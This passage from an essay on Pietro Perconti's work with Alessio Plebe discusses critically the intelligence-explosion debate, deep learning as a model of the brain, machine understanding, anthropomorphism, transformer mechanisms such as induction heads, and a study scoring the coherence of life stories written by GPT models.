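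Those gains came from outside sources, such as natural selection or human programmers. Yudkowsky argues that once AI designs AI, each improvement feeds into the next, and progress could fail to take off only if returns fell very sharply just past the human level. He compares this to a nuclear reactor in which each neutron produces 1.0006 new ones on average, a small surplus that still leads to a meltdown without control rods.

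The outcome depends on how much each round of redesign adds. If every round multiplies a machine's ability by 1.0006, for example, the ability doubles in about 1,156 rounds and keeps doubling. If each gain is instead half the previous one, the total gain never exceeds twice the first. The speed also depends on how long a round takes. At one round a day, the first doubling takes a little over three years, but at one round a month it takes 96. Neutrons multiply in a fraction of a second, so the comparison with a reactor makes self-improvement look faster than the multiplication factor alone can justify.

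Yudkowsky does not describe the argument quite fairly. In the model, each process improves steadily, and the trouble comes from the growing number of processes. Nothing in it connects effort to results in the way he suggests. He divides those who deny an intelligence explosion into people who ignore the feedback from AI designing AI and people who ignore the historical record, and he puts Plebe and Perconti in the second group. But they do discuss the historical record of neuroscience and AI, though not of human evolution.

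If anything, he is too generous on feedback. The chapter raises the possibility that machines will design machines, but its only answer is that none did so in 2012, and its equations leave the possibility out. A machine that could do research might speed up work on each process and also find the hidden ones sooner, and the model cannot show which effect would be larger.

Evolution also raises a problem, which Yudkowsky doesn't spell out, for Plebe and Perconti's assumption that researchers must identify the components of intelligence before they can reproduce them. Natural selection produced human intelligence without identifying any components. Engineers might do something similar by training a system and letting it find its own solutions, in which case the branching of neuroscience would no longer determine how fast artificial intelligence advances.

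### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

The philosopher David Thorstad's doubts in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) deal more directly with feedback. He grants, as Plebe and Perconti do, that machines may approach human intelligence, and concentrates on how fast they would have to improve afterwards. The growth would need to continue until machines far surpassed people, by two or three orders of magnitude on one proposal. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims this strong need correspondingly strong evidence.

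Thorstad expects good ideas to become harder to find, because the easy ones are found first. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and chips kept improving only because companies put in far more labour and money. He argues that artificial researchers would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

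Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a procedure's time become almost instantaneous and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Physical limits, such as the energy a chip can take without overheating, also constrain growth. More computing power does not necessarily bring proportionally more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In weather prediction and games such as chess, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains.

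This is a stronger case than the slowdown hypothesis because it gives reasons to expect falling returns even when machines do the research. But the semiconductor example also supports the opposing view. Chips improved for decades despite falling productivity because the amount of research grew fast enough to compensate. AI systems that can do research can be copied, which might increase the supply of researchers far more than any company could by hiring. Thorstad shows that research problems get harder, but this doesn't settle whether the supply of researchers would grow faster than the difficulty, which is the point in dispute.

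### "Plurality: The End of Singularity?"

By 2020, deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had changed artificial intelligence. In the chapter "Plurality: The End of Singularity?", Plebe and Perconti reconsidered their earlier scepticism in light of what they called the "AI Renaissance" and proposed a "pluralistic" view. The chapter cites several works on neural networks that write computer programs. The lack of such systems had been important to their argument in 2012.

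One sense of "plurality" is that AI consists of many subdomains. In 2012 Plebe and Perconti had argued that the multiplication of subdomains held research back. Now they suggested that combining them could produce something that none of them contained, and even a new kind of singularity. The other sense is that intelligence is spreading through society, in smart devices and on the internet.

This spread leads to what they call the "bearer problem", the detachment of a thought's content from whoever produced it. Ordinarily, a belief that the bridge is closed belongs to somebody. But suppose a navigation service infers from thousands of phones that traffic has stopped, and sends drivers another way. The content "the bridge is closed" affects what people do, though perhaps nobody ever thought it. Plebe and Perconti expected such cases to lead less to superintelligence than to "broken intelligence",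 which nobody owns or uses.

The idea is more original than the slowdown hypothesis, and doesn't depend on AI making slow progress. But people can use information that no one owns. Even if no person was the first to think that a bridge was closed, every driver who turns round is using that information. Today's chatbots also have companies that run them and people who consult them, so they are not broken in the full sense. They are a better example of the bearer problem, since it is often unclear whether anyone stands behind a particular sentence they produce.

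### The hypothesis in late 2026

The evidence from 2012 has not held up well. When *Singularity Hypotheses* came out in April 2013, a deep neural network had already won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Language was an even worse example. Elman had trained his network to predict the next word, and language models have since acquired a wide range of abilities from essentially the same task on a vastly larger scale. This did not require neuroscientists to first explain how the brain processes language. Plebe and Perconti were therefore wrong to think that systems unlike the brain could not contribute to general intelligence.

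Machines have also begun to design algorithms. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found faster ways of multiplying certain matrices, and AI now contributes to AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has repeatedly brought forward its dates for milestones such as an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the next update shortened the group's timelines slightly further.

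An Automated Coder would supply some of the feedback that Plebe and Perconti found no sign of in 2012, but it would not be a singularity. Research can speed up for a while and then run into the bottlenecks Thorstad describes, and even a machine better than every expert would fall well short of being hundreds of times more intelligent than people. The slowdown hypothesis was wrong about the pace of AI, but whether it was right to doubt a singularity is still unresolved.

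## Work with Plebe on deep learning and language models

In 2012 Perconti and Plebe expected little from systems that did not work like a brain. With deep learning they faced the opposite problem, because engineers had built networks with little regard for the brain and some of these networks turned out to resemble it. Language models later raised a similar question about how people use and understand language.

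### Deep learning as an exaptation

In 2020 Perconti and Plebe published "Deep learning and cognitive science" in the journal *Cognition*, urging cognitive scientists to take account of deep learning. Deep learning descends from connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units, but the people behind its recent advances mostly had engineering goals. The networks then proved useful for studying many aspects of cognition, from perception to language. Perconti and Plebe compared this to exaptation in biology, the use of a trait for something other than the function it was selected for.

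Vision was their most striking case. Many cognitive scientists consider a body, action and context essential to real seeing. The convolutional networks used for recognising images worked without any of these and treated each picture as a static input, yet they matched activity in the brain's visual system far better than any rival model. Perconti and Plebe thought cognitive science should try to explain why.

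*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that the match has since weakened. Early in the deep-learning boom, Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons do in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing in monkeys and humans. For several years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted these neurons' responses better. The trend reversed at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The best networks at that point explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks explained less.

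Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks on a second set of recordings. Of these, 111 recognised objects as accurately as people and four did better. EVA-02, a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

To find out why, the researchers asked people to mark the parts of an image that helped them recognise an object, and compared these with the parts that influenced each network's decision. The most accurate networks relied more on cues that people did not use, such as background textures. When they trained networks to rely on the parts people had marked, the match with the neurons improved.

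These results suggest that better engineering will not automatically produce better models of the brain. They fit the comparison with exaptation rather well, because a trait that is useful by accident may not stay useful. In biology, natural selection can then adapt the trait to its new function, as it did when feathers became better suited to flight. Retraining networks on human-chosen features does something similar. Cognitive scientists can still use deep learning, but they may have to adapt the networks themselves instead of borrowing the newest ones.

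### Do machines understand?

The 2020 article was for cognitive scientists. *The Future of the Artificial Mind* (Plebe and Perconti, 2022) covers deep learning more broadly, from its historical origins to machines that outperform people at tasks such as visual recognition. It also covers social questions, including whether people will fall in love with androids. In the last chapter, Plebe and Perconti return to the "bearer problem" from their work on the singularity and add that nobody may be accountable for intelligence that has no clear bearer.

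The next year, Perconti and Plebe defended machine understanding more directly in *Do Machines Really Understand Meaning? (Again)* (2023). They describe AI as resting on the revolutionary idea that machines can understand and produce meaningful language. They argue that the success of deep learning has revived decades-old criticisms of this idea without adding new arguments. They think the critics are reacting to the social impact of the new machines, and that the old objections are inadequate against systems based on deep neural networks.

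John Searle's argument about symbols and understanding is old but may still be good, whatever prompted people to repeat it. It applies to any program, so better performance alone cannot refute it. But deep learning changes what its defenders have to explain. Language models represent words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers learned from text. In one well-known example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "male" and adding "female" gives a result closer to "queen" than to any other word, though nobody wrote a rule for this. A critic can reply that the vectors only relate words to other words, and that understanding "queen" also requires some connection with actual queens.

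Perconti and Plebe reject the old criticisms without adding the common qualification that language models understand, but only shallowly. In their 2025 article on transformers, written with two colleagues, "shallow" refers only to networks with few layers.

Perconti and Plebe were already unconvinced by the philosophical objections to thinking machines in 2011, so language models did not convert them to the idea. But they changed their minds about what existing methods could achieve. In 2012 they had seen little progress on language since 1990; by 2025 they considered it an established fact that machines could pass the Turing test.

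### When to attribute a mind

People attribute minds to many things that do not have them. For example, a driver might say after a near miss that the car is trying to kill her. In *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits*, Bruni, Perconti and Plebe (2018) call this habit "literally wrong" but defend it as a natural and often useful way to understand behaviour. Perconti, who wrote most of the part on everyday thinking, places the habit at the deep, practical level of common sense.

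He describes three cues that trigger it:

- Movement like that of a living thing. People can tell from a walker's movements alone whether the walker is a man or a woman, and in what mood.
- Anything that looks like a face, including patterns that turn out not to be one.
- A gaze that can be met or followed, which allows two individuals to attend to the same thing together.

These cues work automatically, so they are poor evidence of a mind. Perconti suggests that robot designers use them to make machines easier to deal with. He also quotes a proposal that robots should be "humane" more than humanlike, and should have a model of people that lets them predict human needs and limitations.

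The opposite mistake is to deny a mind to something that has one. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this "anthropodenial". Researchers on animal behaviour have long guarded only against attributing too much to animals, often by citing the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that an action should never be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. The anthropologist Matt Cartmill mocked the rule by imagining a parallel one, which would forbid explaining an animal's urine by humanlike kidneys if any other explanation could be found.

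Bruni and colleagues recommend "constructive anthropomorphism", which means using the human mind as a source of hypotheses about an animal and testing them against what is known about it. Jaak Panksepp's work on rats is a successful example. He proposed that rats laugh because he had observed that they make a high-pitched chirp during play. Later research found that rats also chirp when tickled and when researchers stimulate brain circuits that are involved in positive emotion and shared by most mammals.

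This method is harder to apply to a language model, which shares no such circuits with people and has learned from human writing how someone with feelings would talk. A text chatbot also has no face or gaze and does not move, so none of Perconti's three cues explains why people treat it as a person. They do so because of its conversation. Better conversation is not independent evidence of a mind, so researchers need to know how the model produces it.

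### Explaining the transformer

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. In *Making sense of transformer success*, Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2025) argue that philosophers should ask how machines can think instead of whether they can. Engineers know exactly what calculations a transformer performs, but not why these simple calculations produce fluent language and apparent reasoning.

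A critic could object that we must show that machines think before we can ask how they do it. Angius and colleagues reply with a medieval maxim that whatever is actual is possible. Once people had built aeroplanes, the useful question was how flight worked, and the answer covered both birds and jets. But everyone agrees that aeroplanes fly, whereas the critic denies that language models think. Angius and colleagues credit the models with "genuine linguistic competence" in their abstract, but take no final position in the main text on whether the models really think. The research can still go ahead, because how a model answers questions needs explaining whether or not answering them counts as thought.

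They examine three kinds of explanation, all familiar from research on people.

#### Functions

A functional explanation divides an ability into smaller ones, as a physiologist explains circulation by what the heart, arteries and veins each do. Psychologists have looked for such smaller abilities by giving language models tests designed for people. Michal Kosinski tested models with stories in which a character believes something the reader knows to be false. GPT-3.5 did about as well as a three-year-old and GPT-4 about as well as a seven-year-old, though other researchers dispute whether this shows any ability to understand what others think.

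Kim and Schuster tested how well models keep track of objects moved between boxes. GPT-3.5 gave the right contents more than 90% of the time after one move but only a little over 25% after seven. In a third study, GPT-4 resembled people in judging how far a property extends from one category to another. Told that cats have a certain kind of bone, it was more confident that lions have it than that giraffes do. But its judgments did not reflect the fact that an extra example can weaken an argument. If cats and lions have the bone, perhaps all mammals do, but this conclusion is less convincing if crocodiles have it too.

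Angius and colleagues do not claim that these tests are valid for machines. Following the philosopher Robert Cummins, they add that a list of abilities explains nothing until someone finds the parts that carry them out.

#### Mechanisms

Their best example of such parts is the "induction head", which Elhage and colleagues found in very small transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, *x*. In a step called attention, it uses learned matrices to compute a "query", W<sub>Q</sub>*x*, for the current token and a "key", W<sub>K</sub>*x*, for each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more information passes from that earlier token to the current one. Two other matrices, W<sub>V</sub> and W<sub>O</sub>, determine what information passes.

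With one layer of attention, the main thing a model can do is copy, by making tokens that have already appeared more likely to appear again wherever they would fit. With two layers it can also continue a pattern:

[… a, b, … a] → b

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. The first layer has added to "Dalloway" the information that "Mrs" came before it. The second layer uses this information to find "Dalloway" and predict it as the next token. Angius and colleagues compare this explanation to biologists' accounts of how one nerve cell signals to another, which identify the parts and what each does to the next.

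Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The two appear at the same moment in training. When the researchers changed the models' design so that induction heads formed more easily, in-context learning changed at the same point. This intervention is better evidence than the shared timing because it suggests that one causes the other. Angius and colleagues also say that in-context learning is "clearly at the basis" of the models' broader ability to think, but repeating a name is much simpler than solving an unfamiliar problem. They concede that research on mechanisms has so far given only a "scattered and modest" picture.

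#### Comparisons with the brain

The third approach compares a model with the brain of someone processing the same language. Caucheteux and colleagues used brain scans of 304 people listening to stories, gave the same stories to GPT-2, and measured how well the model's activity predicted brain activity. The model's first layers best matched areas that handle the early stages of hearing, and its deeper layers best matched areas that combine information from many sources. The match also improved when they added information about upcoming words, with the largest improvement at a range of eight words. This suggests that the brain predicts further ahead than a model trained to predict only the next word.

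Scientists normally simulate a poorly understood system with a model they designed and understand. When they use a language model to study the brain, they understand neither system. Angius and colleagues call this method "co-simulation" because researchers use the language model to predict brain activity and the brain to form hypotheses about the model. The method may produce useful hypotheses, but two systems can respond to the same features of a story without processing it in the same way. Intervening on one of the systems would test this better, but Angius and colleagues knew of no comparison of language models and brains that had tried it.

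They also cite evidence that the match with the brain improves as language models get larger, at least from 125 million to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In vision, the match improved for years before it reversed, so the trend in language may not continue either.

### Autobiographies by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Perconti and Plebe have also tested language models. In *Narrative coherence in neural language models*, Acciai, Guerrisi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for stories about their "lives" and scored the stories with a method psychologists use on people. The first author, Alessandro Acciai, was Plebe's doctoral student, and Acciai's thesis, *Large Language Models as Cognitive and Psychology Tools* (2025), covers the same scoring method.

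Psychologists associate coherent life stories with a well-integrated sense of self. The method scores each story from 0 to 3 on each of three measures. Context is how clearly the story sets the time and place, chronology is how easily a listener can put the events in order, and theme is how well the narrator develops the meaning of the events and brings them to some resolution.

The researchers told each model to play a person in a certain age range who was talking to a therapist. They used twelve ages from 3 to 52, with five male and five female names. The "therapist" then asked for about 300 words on an important recent event, which could be happy, sad or unspecified. Each model wrote 2,010 stories. Psychologists scored a separate set of 192, and the researchers used most of these to train a version of GPT-3.5 to score the other stories. They kept a fifth of the 192 for testing the scorer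 but do not report how often it agreed with the psychologists.

The table compares the average scores with those from an earlier study of people.

| | Context | Chronology | Theme | Total (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| People | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

Acciai and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are about as coherent as people, or more so. The total scores support this, but both models did worse than people on chronology, and age had the opposite effect on them. People tell more coherent stories as they grow up, and become less coherent again after about 50. GPT-3.5's average fell from 5.5 when it played children to 3.1 when it played a 52-year-old, and GPT-4's fell from 6.3 to 5.5. The overall averages weight all twelve ages equally, and six of those ages are between 3 and 11, so GPT-3.5's close match with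 people depends partly on how many children it played.

The researchers suggest that the models may lower their performance to suit the age they are asked to play. That would explain low scores for children, but the children scored highest. In one of GPT-4's stories, a four-year-old called Emma gives an orderly account of her birthday, from the pancakes at breakfast to the teddy bear she now sleeps with. The subject matter suits her age, but a real four-year-old could not tell the story nearly as well.

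Sad stories were the most coherent overall, which agrees with research on people. In both models, though, they scored slightly lower on chronology than stories with no specified mood. The narrator's gender made no significant difference.

The abstract describes the models' unity of knowledge as "comparable to the integration of the self in human beings". The conclusion makes only the weaker claim that they can simulate a coherent human speaker. This claim is more reasonable, because the models had no past to integrate and invented a new person each time. OpenAI has since replaced both models with several newer generations, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

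Acciai, Perconti and Plebe had presented what appears to be the same experiment at a workshop in November 2024. Their paper, *Social sentience in neural language models*, interpreted it more boldly. They proposed that language models may be developing "narrative awareness", which they describe as a prelude to consciousness in humans, because so much of the models' training text records people dealing with one another. The experiment did not test this explanation. Researchers could test it by training similar models on text with more or less social interaction and comparing their stories. Even a clear difference would show that social text teaches a model to tell better stories, not that the model is aware of anything.

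### *Turing's Vision* and public comments

Plebe and Perconti published a second book in English, *Turing's Vision: How AI Is Shaping the World*, in 2025. The subtitle suggests a broader subject than their 2022 book, which was about the artificial mind.

Perconti also addresses a general audience. His CV lists articles for national newspapers as well as the *Giornale di Sicilia* and the Palermo edition of *La Repubblica*, and interviews on the public radio stations Radio1 and Radio3, but gives no titles or dates for them. In 2024 Evgeny Loginov, who later commented on "Rethinking subjectivity", interviewed him for a Russian journal under the title "Italian Philosophy, Consciousness and Sex with Robots". The CV records no position on AI risk or regulation.

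His three 2025 papers on language models do not take a position on these questions either. The 2022 book comes closest. It raises the concern that nobody will be accountable for widespread artificial intelligence, but that concern leaves open what governments should do.
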